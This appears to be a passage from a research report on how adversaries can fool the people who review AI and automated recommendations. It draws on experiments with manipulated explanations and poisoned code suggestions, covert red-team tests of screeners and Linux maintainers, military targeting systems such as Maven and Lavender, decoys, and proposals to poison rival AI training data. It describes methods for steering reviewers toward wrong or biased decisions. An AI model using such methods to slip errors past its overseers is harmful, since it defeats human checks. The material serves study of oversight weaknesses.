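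The most effective misleading explanations cited sources or statistics, or used equations, usually in a neutral tone. The experiment included no wrong answers without explanations, so it cannot show how much trust the explanations added. It also measured trust, and people may accept an answer they do not fully trust. In a survey by Oh and colleagues, 51% of users said they trusted completion tools always or often, but only 12% said the same of generation tools. Yet developers in their experiment accepted far more poisoned code from the generation tool.

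The results also suggest that attackers may have less reason to delay attacks than an earlier model by the same three researchers implied. In that model, attackers had reason to limit their attacks because each visible error lowered trust in later answers. In the experiment, trust depended mainly on the current explanation and carried over only a little from one question to the next, although it fell gradually when people noticed several errors.

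Explanations can influence decisions even when the recommendation stays the same. In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Yin (2024) gave people four tasks: judging whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, whether a text was biased, and whether a text was toxic. People saw the AI's recommendation and how much each feature or word had supposedly contributed to it.

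Li and Yin first collected decisions from 272 people and trained a small neural network to predict them. They then searched for the explanation most likely to produce the decision they wanted. If *x* is the case, *m* the AI's recommendation (+1 or −1), *e* the list of contributions and *t* the decision the attacker wants, the problem is

maximise P(person decides *t*, given *x*, *m* and *e*), subject to Σ *e*ᵢ having the same sign as *m*

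This resembles an evasion attack in which a model of the person replaces the image classifier. The condition keeps the explanation consistent with the recommendation, and the attacker does not need access to the AI that made the recommendation.

In one task, the researchers tried to make people predict that Black defendants would reoffend and white defendants would not. In another, they tried to make people judge men as high earners and women as low earners. The manipulated explanations increased unfairness between groups on at least one of two measures in three of the four tasks. The evidence of an increase was weaker in the fourth task, judging toxic text.

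People rated the manipulated explanations as about as transparent, useful and trustworthy as the ordinary ones. Li and Yin conclude that people generally failed to notice anything abnormal. This is plausible, but they inferred it from the ratings, and someone could have noticed an odd explanation and still rated it as useful. They did not report asking participants whether anything seemed wrong.

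### Errors that people can check

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, measured how people review AI output when the evidence is on the same screen. They showed 2,784 people ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table appeared below a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from it, and participants had to say whether the figure was correct. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves and copied the kinds of mistakes that language models make.

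Participants corrected 82% of the figures with a simple slip, such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of the figures copied from the wrong cell, such as one for another year. They corrected only 31% when they had to apply the definitions printed below the table. They had all the information in each case, but finding the last kind of error took understanding as well as comparison.

People can also wrongly reject a correct figure for the same reason. In one table, the AI's figure was right, but participants needed to know about two methods of counting emissions from purchased electricity to see why, and only 21% accepted it. An adversary who wanted people to accept a false figure would therefore choose an error that depends on a definition rather than a typing error.

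Many people who accept poisoned code would probably miss the flaw even if someone warned them. Oh and colleagues asked the 238 people in their survey, mostly computer science students, to find the vulnerable lines in two short pieces of code. 41% found the flaw in how one piece handled its key, 18.5% found the encryption flaw in the other, and only 8.4% found both.

How a system asks for corrections also affects how often people reject its advice. Beck and colleagues required half of the participants to type in the right value whenever they rejected the AI's figure. These participants rejected fewer figures overall, missing more errors but also wrongly rejecting fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and the researchers found no clear difference after adjusting for other factors. In signal-detection terms, the extra work seems to have shifted the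 criterion, making participants less willing to reject a figure, without improving sensitivity. A system that lets an officer approve a strike with one click but asks for a written reason to refuse would probably have a similar effect.

People with a more negative view of AI were more accurate, mainly because they missed fewer errors, though they also rejected more correct figures. Their readiness to reject figures helped in an experiment where four of the seven scored figures were wrong, but it might reduce accuracy where errors are rarer. Suppose a sceptic catches 70% of errors and wrongly rejects 20% of correct figures, while a trusting person catches 60% and wrongly rejects 12%. If four in seven figures are wrong, as in the experiment, the sceptic is right 74% of the time and the trusting person 72%. If only 5% are wrong, the sceptic is right 80% of the time and the trusting person 87%.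 An employer who selected sceptical reviewers on the basis of such an experiment could therefore lower overall accuracy, though this might be worthwhile if missed errors did serious harm.

### Time, skill and incentives

Short deadlines do not explain most of the difference between these studies. The cadets gave up few right answers even though they had only seconds to identify an aircraft, whereas the developers gave up many despite having much longer. The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but extra time helps only if people use it to check the right thing. Participants in the emissions study spent about as long on wrong figures (54 seconds) as on correct ones (55 seconds). Those who spent the most time overall found more errors after adjustment for other factors, but also rejected more correct figures.

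Skill seems to help when it applies to the particular error. The cadets were much better at recognising aircraft than the public, and people who knew the answer to a question trusted a false explanation less. General experience with AI or with the job may not be enough. Horowitz and Kahn's 2024 study found that automation bias varied with people's AI background in a way that resembled the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate what they know. According to Kahn and colleagues, only 25 of that study's 9,000 participants answered both questions about AI correctly, compared with 33 of the 236 cadets.

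Small payments don't seem to matter, although other incentives may. Beck and colleagues offered half of their participants a £0.75 bonus for being among the most accurate 10%, and it made no meaningful difference. They suggest that people were already trying hard, or that the bonus was too small or too hard to win. Neither explanation is a reason to expect much from a larger bonus when people lack the knowledge to find the error.

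*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), a review of earlier experiments, puts more emphasis on whether participants have a stake in the result. It found that many of the studies reporting automation bias had used online workers on unfamiliar tasks, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Four studies that found no such bias had all used experts on tasks suited to their field. This could be because the experts cared more about the result, but they also knew more about the task. Wrong advice still misled many of the clinicians and developers, who were professionals doing familiar work.

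In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), 44 professional developers completed tasks with and without Copilot, which nobody had tampered with. None produced a fully secure program either way, even though they knew that the researchers would evaluate security, and many did not realise that their programs were insecure.

Wrong advice was also unusually common in most of these studies. It made up about half of the recommendations in the aircraft test and three quarters of the answers in the test of misleading explanations. People who review a reliable system's advice every day will see errors far less often. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. An adversary who rarely interferes with a reliable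 system may therefore mislead people in a larger share of attempts than these experiments suggest.

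## Red-team exercises and covert tests of reviewers

In a covert test, an organisation plants a false item in ordinary work and records whether staff catch it. The staff are busy, real threats are rare, and the item arrives without warning. A red team, the testers who play the adversary, can therefore measure how well staff detect threats under normal working conditions, which experiments with willing participants cannot do. The best-known results come from airports and public buildings, and most of them describe the failure of a whole checkpoint, of which the reviewer is only one part.

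### What the 2015 airport tests measured

In June 2015 ABC News reported that undercover testers had carried mock explosives or banned weapons through American airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, 2015, *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports*). ABC got the figure from officials briefed on an audit by the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), the agency that screens passengers. Officials also confirmed the figure to CNN, according to CBS 58's *TSA screeners failed tests to detect explosives, weapons*. The inspector general withheld the number of tests and the results from the public summary, *Covert Testing of the Transportation Security Administration's Passenger Screening Technologies and Processes* (DHS Office of Inspector General, 2015).

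Three catches in 70 attempts is a detection rate of 4%. If the attempts were a fair sample, the true rate was probably between 1% and 12%, so chance alone is unlikely to explain such a poor result. The 4% is the rate for the whole checkpoint, where a machine and a person work in sequence. The body scanners ran software that drew a box around anything unusual on a generic outline of a body, and a screener then had to check what was there. Each box is a candidate in the same sense as an entry on the officer's list of launchers, and a screener who sees no box has little reason to search.

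The public figure doesn't show how often the equipment raised an alarm. Screeners caught 9% of the flagged testers if the equipment flagged 35 of the 70, but 75% if it flagged only four. In at least one case, a tester set off a metal detector and the pat-down that followed missed a fake explosive taped to his back.

Roth (2015), in *Discussing the Transportation Security Administration's Efforts to Address Inspector General Findings*, testified as inspector general that the testers in the 2015 TSA audit were auditors without special knowledge or training. In 2013 TSA's administrator, John Pistole, had told Congress that red-team members were "super terrorists" who knew the agency's procedures exactly and could hide things better than any real terrorist. Such expertise would be a good reason to discount a high failure rate, but that reason does not apply to the 2015 audit. The auditors got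 consistent results at all eight airports they visited, though news reports had said there were "dozens". Roth blamed technology, procedures and human error, and said that some layers of security were "simply missing".

### Why the tester matters

Later audits disclosed even less. DHS OIG's *Covert Testing of TSA's Screening Checkpoint Effectiveness* (2017) reports weaknesses in screeners' performance, equipment and procedures, but gives no failure rates. In *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports*, Kerley and Cook (2017) quoted a source who said that the TSA had failed more than half of the tests. When asked whether the figure was 80%, the source said that this was "in the ballpark". The fall from 96% to about 80% may not be an improvement, because outsiders don't know whether the two audits used similar items or hiding places. Tests of checked baggage screening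 in 2022 also found weaknesses, according to DHS OIG's *Vulnerabilities Continue to Exist in TSA's Checked Baggage Screening* (2022), but the results are again secret.

TSA also runs its own covert tests, and its experience shows how easily such tests can lose their secrecy. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, compared two sets of these tests in *Aviation Security* (2019). Staff at each airport ran one set with locally recruited testers, and teams from headquarters ran the other, using the same scenarios at the same kinds of checkpoint. GAO analysed about 12,000 tests from the 2017 fiscal year and 3,600 from the first half of 2018. In all three six-month periods, checkpoint screeners caught fewer items when the testers came from headquarters, and the gap exceeded TSA's own limit for reliable results. The two sets agreed for checked baggage.

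Screeners passed every locally run test that GAO watched but failed many of the headquarters tests, probably because they recognised the local ones. At one airport, the official in charge of testing stood at the checkpoint during the tests. At another, a screener told GAO that officers often knew about a test because the same bag came through every time. TSA was still reporting the local results to the White House budget office as a measure of performance.

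About 80 local teams built their own test items from partly improvised materials, so some were easier to find than others. A separate TSA office used stricter methods. It chose airports at random, tested several checkpoints at once, and left after a single round because word of a test spreads quickly. One of its scenarios involved 280 attempts, enough to estimate a detection rate to within about six percentage points if the attempts were independent.

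Even a perfectly covert test measures only how well reviewers handle the attacks that somebody chose to try. TSA's risk assessment for 2016 included 20 attack scenarios that used the faster lanes for low-risk passengers. Only one of the 30 scenarios that the airport and headquarters teams drew on in 2017 involved such a lane, so TSA would have learned little about those lanes from a high score on the other 29.

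Weaknesses found in tests do not always get fixed. In 2015, TSA set up a process to fix those its own tests revealed. By September 2018, its testers had submitted nine weaknesses, and TSA had formally resolved none of them through the process. It sometimes took TSA seven months just to decide which office was responsible.

Secrecy can make this worse. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* describes an audit that the inspector general issued in November 2025, after a red team had tested airport checkpoints. The auditors questioned whether scanners could detect threats hidden in shoes, which passengers no longer had to take off. DHS classified a key finding as Top Secret and limited it to 13 named people, none of them in TSA's leadership. By the following March, TSA had still not sent the inspector general a formal response. IBTimes UK's *Watchdog Claims Kristi Noem Ended Shoes-Off Rule Despite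 TSA Warning* reports that DHS and TSA call the audit misleading and cite more than 1,000 red-team tests as evidence that the new policy is safe. The number of tests can't show whether the policy is safe unless the number of failures is also known.

In testimony to Congress, the DHS inspector general's office described four rounds of covert tests since 2014 and said the findings were consistent with TSA's internal testing (DHS OIG, 2019). Outsiders can't check which internal tests the office meant, and GAO's comparison shows that the choice of tests matters.

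### Guards at public buildings

GAO's *Federal Protective Service* (2025) gives counts for a less sensitive setting, federal offices where guards screen visitors. In 27 tests at 14 buildings, investigators carried in a bag containing a police baton, pepper spray or a multi-tool with a knife, and guards caught the item 14 times. The Federal Protective Service, which oversees the guards but hires them through private security companies, ran similar tests between 2020 and 2023. Guards missed about half of the items in the 488 usable cases.

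In another investigation, GAO sent people carrying a prohibited knife into 30 medical facilities for veterans. Government Executive's *VA security personnel aren't detecting knives or booze* (2026) reports that staff missed the knife at all 30.

| Covert test | Items caught | Attempts | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airport checkpoints, reported in 2015 | 3 | 70 | 4% |
| Federal buildings, the service's own tests, reported in 2010 | 18 | 53 | 34% |
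| Federal buildings, GAO's tests, reported in 2025 | 14 | 27 | 52% |
| Veterans' medical facilities, tested in 2025 | 0 | 30 | 0% |

The rates in the table do not rank the guards. Only two of the 30 medical facilities had metal detectors, and one of those was switched off. At the other, the alarm sounded and the officers did nothing. That was the only one of the 30 tests in which a person had a machine's warning to act on, and one case is not enough to estimate a rate.

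Small samples limit the other figures too. Catching 14 of 27 attempts is consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from about a third to nearly 70%. GAO also states that results from its sample of 30 medical facilities cannot be generalised.

The federal guards had meanwhile found more than 750,000 prohibited items in four years of ordinary work. This count leaves out every item they missed, whereas covert tests can count misses because the testers know what they planted. If guards missed half of what visitors carried, as in the tests, another 750,000 items would have entered the buildings. The share they missed was probably lower, because most real visitors forget they are carrying a pocketknife and do not try to hide it.

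A failed test shows that guards missed an item, but not why. The service's database gave "human factor" as the reason in more than 80% of the cases GAO examined, although some of the written accounts described faulty equipment, or guards who had found the item but failed to report it. TSA's testers also had trouble identifying causes. They had to attribute each failure to a lack of knowledge, a lack of skill or a failure to take the procedure seriously, and several told GAO that they chose one by default after ruling out the other two. To improve its reviewers, an agency needs to know whether they never received a warning, misread it or ignored it.

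### Flawed patches for Linux

Reviewing other programmers' code is much closer to reviewing an AI system's proposals. The maintainers of the kernel, or core, of Linux, a free operating system, decide which proposed changes, called patches, to accept from people they have often never met. In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota sent them patches under false names to see whether deliberately flawed code would get through. The researchers called these patches "hypocrite commits".

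Sources differ on the number of patches. Cook (2021), a member of the Linux Foundation's technical advisory board, lists five submissions in the message *Re: Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident*. The University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) counts four, because it treats the earliest as an honest bug fix. One of those four was valid code. According to Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*, which quotes the Linux news site LWN, the other three contained real bugs, and maintainers accepted none of them.

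The maintainers rejected all three patches, but not always because of the planted bug, so their detection rate was lower than their rejection rate. Similarly, an officer might refuse to strike balloons because they are beside a clinic, while still believing they are launchers. A more careful attacker could have fixed whatever the maintainers objected to and resubmitted the patch with the bug still in it.

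Three attempts are also far too few to show how often maintainers miss such patches. If they normally let 60% through, they would still stop three in a row about 6% of the time. TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches* reports the advisory board's finding that none of the buggy code reached the main kernel. That is reassuring about those patches but is little evidence that maintainers would stop the next one. In the LWN discussion *An update on the UMN affair*, viro (2021) argued that research into what makes reviewers careless would be very valuable, but would need valid statistics and reasonably large datasets. viro also doubted that a malicious patch looks any different from an honest mistake. If that is right, maintainers can reject bad code without learning that it was malicious.

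The affair also caused a false alarm. In April 2021 the university submitted five more patches, which it describes as superfluous and of poor quality but sent in good faith. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel developer, asked others to stop accepting the university's patches and to review everything it had contributed before. Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal* puts the total at 435 contributions. A public notice said that the university's contributions had been found to be in "bad faith", wording that Cook later called "sub-optimal" because it did not separate malicious changes from valid fixes. Three planted bugs made reviewers distrust hundreds of honest contributions, much as a few decoys can lead an officer to reject real launchers.

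Much of the anger concerned consent. The researchers had used the maintainers' time without asking, and the university apologised for the extra work and for an "inappropriately designed" project. The researchers withdrew their paper. Warning every maintainer would have spoiled the test, but airport testers face the same problem and notify the airport's security director and the local police just before they begin. A few senior maintainers could similarly have given permission and stopped any flawed patch that passed review. The advisory board proposed a guide to good practice for researchers, according to LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair*.

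### Why rare items are easier to miss

Covert tests keep fakes rare, as they are in ordinary work, while most laboratory tests make them common. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner reported in *Nature* that people searching pictures miss more targets when targets are rare. Their participants looked for tools among overlapping images of other objects, a task designed to resemble baggage screening. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did, although the tools were no harder to see in the last case.

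This seems to happen because people who seldom find a target stop searching sooner and demand stronger evidence before they report one. In later experiments, Wolfe and colleagues found that false alarms fell as misses rose, while sensitivity stayed about the same. Rarity therefore mostly affects the criterion, raising it where a warning would lower it.

Some of the misses may have been hasty answers. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff showed in 2007 that the effect largely disappeared when people could correct an answer they had given too quickly. Wolfe's group then let people correct their answers in a test with more complicated, baggage-like pictures, but they still missed many rare targets. Allowing corrections therefore helps when reviewers answer too quickly, but not when they never saw the target.

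Professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. In a 2013 study by Wolfe and colleagues, 125 newly trained airport screeners searched simulated bags as part of their final evaluation. They found a larger share of the threats when half of the bags contained one than when at most one in twenty did. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe tested radiologists the same year by slipping 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a clinic's normal work over several months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When some of them read the same set in a laboratory session, where half of the cases were cancer, they missed 12%.

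Manipulated items could be rarer still. Mitroff and Adam Biggs analysed millions of searches from a mobile game about inspecting luggage. Players found about 92% of the objects that appeared in more than 1% of bags, but only about 27% of those in fewer than 0.15%. Players have less at stake than screeners, and they may not have learned what the rarest objects look like. A reviewer who has never seen a good decoy would have the same problem.

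When fakes are rare, reviewers are often right to be cautious about flagging items, so making them more suspicious is not an easy remedy. The ordinary reviewer in the earlier calculations has a d′ of about 1.3 and detects 45% of fakes. If one item in 1,000 is fake, and approving a fake is 100 times as bad as rejecting a genuine item, the best criterion for this reviewer would catch only 13% of fakes. Among 10,000 items, ten of them fake, the reviewer would catch one or two fakes and wrongly reject about 80 genuine items.

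The mammogram study gives direct reason to doubt that laboratory detection rates for fakes would hold where fakes are rare, because those rates come from tests where fakes were common. However, the studies of cancers and weapons did not involve a deceptive machine. When software has already picked out a candidate and given it a high confidence score, the reviewer may expect it to be genuine even more strongly than a screener expects a bag to be harmless.

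### What military red teams have tested

Military red-teaming of AI has mostly tested whether the software fails. In 2019 DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced GARD, a programme to develop defences against attacks on machine learning and tools for testing those defences. Its tests measured how much a model's accuracy fell under attack. A newer DARPA programme, SABER, aims to build a red team that can attack AI-enabled ground and air vehicles in realistic conditions. This is closer to operational use, but disabling a vehicle's software does not show whether a person would have noticed the attack and intervened.

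In a Pentagon pilot that reported results in January 2025, more than 200 clinicians and health-care analysts tested three language models that summarised medical notes or answered medical questions. They reported over 800 possible weaknesses. Because they had been told to look for errors, the result does not show how often a busy doctor would catch one.

US Air Force exercises in 2025, some with British and Canadian personnel, tested a stage closer to the final decision. They compared battle plans produced by software with plans produced by people, and the published results covered speed and tactical quality. A plan can score well on both even if it relies on a false report of the enemy's location. RAND's field trial with the Jeep, described earlier, measured whether patches fooled the detector and did not include a human reviewer.

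None of these projects has published a detection rate for soldiers or analysts who review recommendations that an adversary has manipulated. If an army has measured this rate and keeps it secret, as TSA does with its own, the public would learn it only through a leak or a selective announcement. A number released either way might not be typical, because officials who want more money and officials who want to defend a system have reasons to release different numbers.

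One successful attack does not show how often reviewers miss attacks. In 2013 a tester with a fake bomb got past a metal detector and a pat-down at Newark airport, but this could happen at a checkpoint that catches 95% of attempts. At that rate, someone who tried 20 times would have a 64% chance of getting through at least once. A smuggler who is caught usually cannot try again, but someone with many cheap inflatable decoys can, so a reviewer who catches 95% of the decoys may still approve many strikes on the rest.

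A useful military test would record separately whether the software listed the planted item, whether the reviewer recognised it as false, and what the reviewer decided. It would also need about 100 planted items to give an estimate accurate to within ten percentage points. If the testers kept these as rare as one in 1,000, reviewers would have to work through 100,000 candidates, which would take more than 550 hours at 20 seconds each.

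## Deception and human review in deployed systems

The public has no published detection rates for military reviewers and has to rely on less direct evidence. Officials have described how quickly the American military strikes targets with the help of AI, and Israeli officers have told journalists how long they spent on each name on a list. Other evidence comes from adversaries' decoys and from the fake reviews and hidden instructions found in shops, papers and job applications.

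### Maven and the time left for review

The Maven Smart System is the US military's main decision-support system for choosing targets. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the American think tank CSIS, explains how people use it. Image-recognition models search satellite pictures and drone video and draw a yellow box around each possible target. A user can select a box, compare the available aircraft or missiles by distance, fuel and time to strike, and order the attack in the same program. Analysts are still responsible for checking the AI's labels, a step that CSIS calls quick and straightforward.

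The US used Maven heavily in the war that it and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. Senior officials said it identified top-priority targets and helped choose the weapons (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). CSIS reports that Maven helped the US strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Pentagon's chief AI officer later put the total at 13,000 targets in 38 days (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The number of users grew from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 in September.

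The US therefore struck a target about every 86 seconds on the first day and every four minutes over the whole campaign. These figures don't show how long anyone looked at a target, because many people worked at the same time and some target files were years old. In an interview for *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Steven Feldstein, a former US official, called the time for review "exceedingly small" but gave no number. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, wrote that people will always make the final decisions, while AI can reduce processes that took hours or days to seconds. His statement, quoted in *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), doesn't show how much of the saved time came from shortening the decision itself.

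Staffing figures help show how much attention each target can get. In *Building the Tech Coalition*, Probasco (2024) studied the army corps that helped develop Maven. In exercises, about 20 people using the system matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people in the Iraq war. Army leaders hoped that firing units would eventually make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If a cell of 20 reached that rate and did nothing else, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time.

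Automation could also give reviewers more time. Drew Cukor, the first director of the project behind Maven, said that staff used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. Software that collects the data could leave an analyst hours to look for a sagging barrel or missing tracks. However, a large cut in staff can cancel this benefit. If 2,000 people each spend 3% of their time on analysis, they do as much of it as 60 full-time analysts, and a cell of 20 can do at most a third as much. The comparison is rough, because not all of the 2,000 were analysts, but it suggests that Maven can save much work and still reduce the total time people spend thinking about targets.

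Faster systems also spread false information more quickly. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* cites an American general who credited AI with cutting the time it took threat intelligence to reach pilots from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. That speed protects crews when the warning is right, but a warning about a spoofed missile battery could reach the cockpit just as fast, before anyone had checked it against another source.

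### Twenty seconds for each name in Gaza

In April 2024 the magazine +972 published an investigation of Lavender, software that Israel used in Gaza to find members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. According to its sources, unnamed Israeli officers, Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 and listed as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants, Fortune (2024) reports. Longreads' *Lavender the AI Machine Directing Israel's Bombing Spree in Gaza* (2024) quotes the investigation's claim that one source normally spent about "20 seconds" on each target, just to make sure the target was male. Officers knew that the system was wrong about 10% of the time. The army disputes their account.

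At 20 seconds each, one person could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours. With a 10% error rate, about 3,700 would be wrong. Checking the target's sex would catch a phone that a suspect had passed to his wife, but not one passed to his son. If a third of the wrong entries were women and the check caught all of them, the share of wrong entries would fall only from 10% to about 7%.

According to Common Dreams, the source, whom +972 called B., also described checking dozens of targets a day and having "zero added value as a human". Fifty 20-second checks take about 17 minutes, so the number of names alone does not explain why the checks were so short. B. may have had other duties, but also said that officers at first checked the machine's output for errors and later came to rely on it, which fits the usual pattern of automation bias.

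Israel's other well-known system, Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), suggests buildings and other objects to attack. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said in 2023 that the army's software had produced 100 new targets a day, up from 50 a year in Gaza, and that the army attacked half of them. The other half could include targets that people rejected, postponed or never got round to, so the figures don't show how often reviewers rejected a target. An Israeli intelligence source told Middle East Eye that human review of every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all", according to The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza*.

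The Israeli military (IDF) describes a much more careful process. In a statement it updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) says that a trained analyst independently examines the software's suggestion, an authorised intelligence officer then approves the target, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. Its rules forbid staff to rely on either system alone. In a reply to the Guardian, the IDF called Lavender "simply a database" that cross-references intelligence, and denied that it is a list of people the army may attack.

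These accounts conflict over what Lavender is, but less clearly over how people reviewed its output, because the IDF describes what its rules require and the officers describe what they did. Someone could look at a target for 20 seconds and still formally satisfy a rule that demands an examination. Logs of the time per target and the share of suggestions that analysts rejected would settle much of the dispute, but neither IDF statement includes such figures. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* argues that outsiders cannot fully judge the reports without access to the systems, and Fortune notes that it could not verify the unnamed sources. The 20-second figure is one officer's estimate for one period of the war, and it would be a mistake to treat it as an average for the whole army.

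### What the rules ask of review

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The 2023 version also requires realistic tests against adaptive adversaries who use practicable countermeasures. An inflatable launcher is one such countermeasure, so such a test would suit the officer's list of candidates well.

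But the directive covers only weapon systems. Maven recommends a target, and a person then sends a missile, so the directive may cover the missile but not the software that recommended its target, even though the software had more influence on what the missile hit. However, Probasco names the directive as the main policy guiding the US military's responsible use of AI, alongside a 2021 memorandum that applies more broadly. The law of war also binds commanders whatever software they use. Still, general guidance is weaker than a specific duty to test a system against an enemy's deceptions, and the directive does not appear to require such tests for decision-support systems.

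The European Union's AI Act covers some decision-support systems, including hiring software, but exempts those used only for military purposes. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Reviewers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias and override the output. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust, and to resist attempts to alter their output, including through data poisoning and inputs made to fool a model.

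Neither Article 14 nor Article 15 sets a minimum time per decision or a detection rate. Article 14 concerns what reviewers are able to do, so an employer might comply even if its recruiters almost never overrode a ranking, as long as they could. Article 15 applies more clearly to hidden text in a résumé than to an invented job, because an invented job exploits no weakness in the software and could also fool a recruiter.

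Under the Act, these duties were originally due to apply to hiring software in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, and in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to postpone the date to December 2027. Employers' current practice is therefore weak evidence of whether the two articles work.

### Decoys in Ukraine

Russia sends unarmed decoys made of foam and wood into Ukraine alongside its armed drones. Maurin cites media reports that decoys make up half of a typical swarm, while a spokesman for Ukraine's air force has put the share at about 40%. Each decoy costs less than $10,000, while a Western interceptor missile costs several hundred thousand dollars or more. If defenders fired a $500,000 missile at each of 50 decoys, they would spend $25 million to destroy less than $500,000 worth of decoys.

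Defenders lose less money to decoys when their interceptors are cheaper. Ukraine's Sting interceptor drone costs about $2,500, so a $9,000 decoy would have to draw four of them before it cost the defenders more than it cost Russia. The decoy would still occupy a crew that might otherwise have been chasing an armed drone.

A crew may shoot at a drone even if it believes the drone is probably a decoy. Suppose the crew is 90% sure, but an armed drone would do $1 million of damage. Leaving the drone alone risks $100,000 of damage on average, so a $2,500 interceptor is well worth using. The number of decoys that defenders shoot down is therefore a poor measure of how many fooled them.

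Ground decoys give somewhat better evidence of mistaken identity, because an attacker has less reason to waste a scarce missile on something it suspects is wood. In August 2022 the Washington Post reported that wooden copies of the American HIMARS rocket launcher had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. Drones had spotted the copies and sent their positions to ships in the Black Sea. Metinvest, a Ukrainian steel company, also makes dummy guns and radars, and has produced wooden howitzers for less than $1,000 each. Soldiers have also put out mannequins in uniform, hoping that a drone pilot will attack them or at least stop to look.

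In all these cases people chose the targets, or the reports do not establish that AI did. Two minutes after Maurin's fake radio call at Pokrovsk, a drone camera showed two Russian soldiers leaving a bunker with an unarmed third person, apparently a prisoner, to check the trench he had claimed to hold. Maurin saw people react to a false signal, and he is careful to call the effect of such deception on automated classifiers "my proposal, not an observed result".

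Maurin also doubts that the same decoy would keep working. A classifier trained on confirmed examples could learn to recognize it as fake, so a new signature may be useful only until the enemy has collected enough examples. These reservations are more persuasive because he founded a company that makes decoys and has a commercial reason to promote them.

### Plans to deceive an enemy's AI

Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* describes a doctrine, set out by Chinese military writers, for attacking the data, algorithms and computing power behind an enemy's AI. Attacks on data include false signals, poisoned examples and coatings that make one vehicle look like another to cameras, radar and heat sensors. Attacks on algorithms use inputs designed to exploit a model's weaknesses. Attacks on computing power range from strikes on data centres to floods of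 electronic noise that keep computers busy. The noise could leave a reviewer with late or incomplete information, though it would not make a decoy more convincing.

The army has tried part of this in exercises. At Zhurihe, a training ground in the Gobi Desert, a Red force set out decoy guns and imitated the signatures of real units. The opposing Blue force, which used AI-assisted targeting, fired at these false targets and revealed the positions of its own guns. Red destroyed more than half of Blue's fire units. Of these cases, this is the closest to an observed effect on military AI, but the evidence comes from a staged exercise and the winning commander's explanation. The account does not separate the software's mistakes from its users' mistakes or give the number of decoys Blue recognised.

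Chinese companies sell equipment that suits the doctrine. One advertises full-size inflatable radar vehicles with remote-controlled moving parts, and another lists devices that generate false radar targets. These advertisements are evidence of demand, but they don't show how well the products work. China's planners also worry about their own reviewers. The military's newspaper, PLA Daily, has warned commanders against depending too much on technology.

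*Pentagon wants to use AI-generated 'personalities' for decoy cellphones* (Peck, 2026) describes a Pentagon request to small companies, opened in September 2026, for decoy phones whose generated "personalities" behave like real people. Phones constantly reveal data such as their location and device number, from which an enemy's AI can learn a person's routine and notice when it changes. A reviewer would find it very hard to recognize a decoy, because the evidence would be weeks of plausible movements rather than a picture with a visible flaw.

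*Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), written by a US Army lawyer and published by the Lieber Institute, argues that the US should attack earlier, by secretly corrupting the data on which rivals train their military AI, possibly through an engineer inside a rival's programme. The article concedes that poisoning might only make misidentification more likely. It also suggests that the attacker could gain from being found out, because the enemy might then abandon its software for slower human decisions.

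| Deception | Status | Effect on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fake radio call at Pokrovsk | Used in combat | None claimed; soldiers reacted |
| Russian decoy drones | Used in combat | Proposed; they draw interceptors, but nobody has shown publicly that they fool classifiers |
| Decoy guns at Zhurihe | Used in an exercise | Reported, without error rates |
| Decoy phones with personalities | Requested from companies | Proposed |
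| Secret poisoning of rivals' training data | Suggested by an army lawyer | Proposed |

### False positions at sea and in the air

Spoofed positions are already common. On the first day of the Iran war, the maritime data company Windward counted more than 1,100 ships in the region with disrupted navigation or tracking signals. Maps showed some of them at airports or on Iranian land. These errors are obvious, unlike the slow drift described earlier.

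In May 2025 the container ship MSC Antonia ran aground in the Red Sea near Jeddah after its reported position jumped around. Maritime analysts blamed interference with satellite navigation. A false position plausibly misled the crew, but a grounding can have several causes, and the tracking data does not show what the crew believed.

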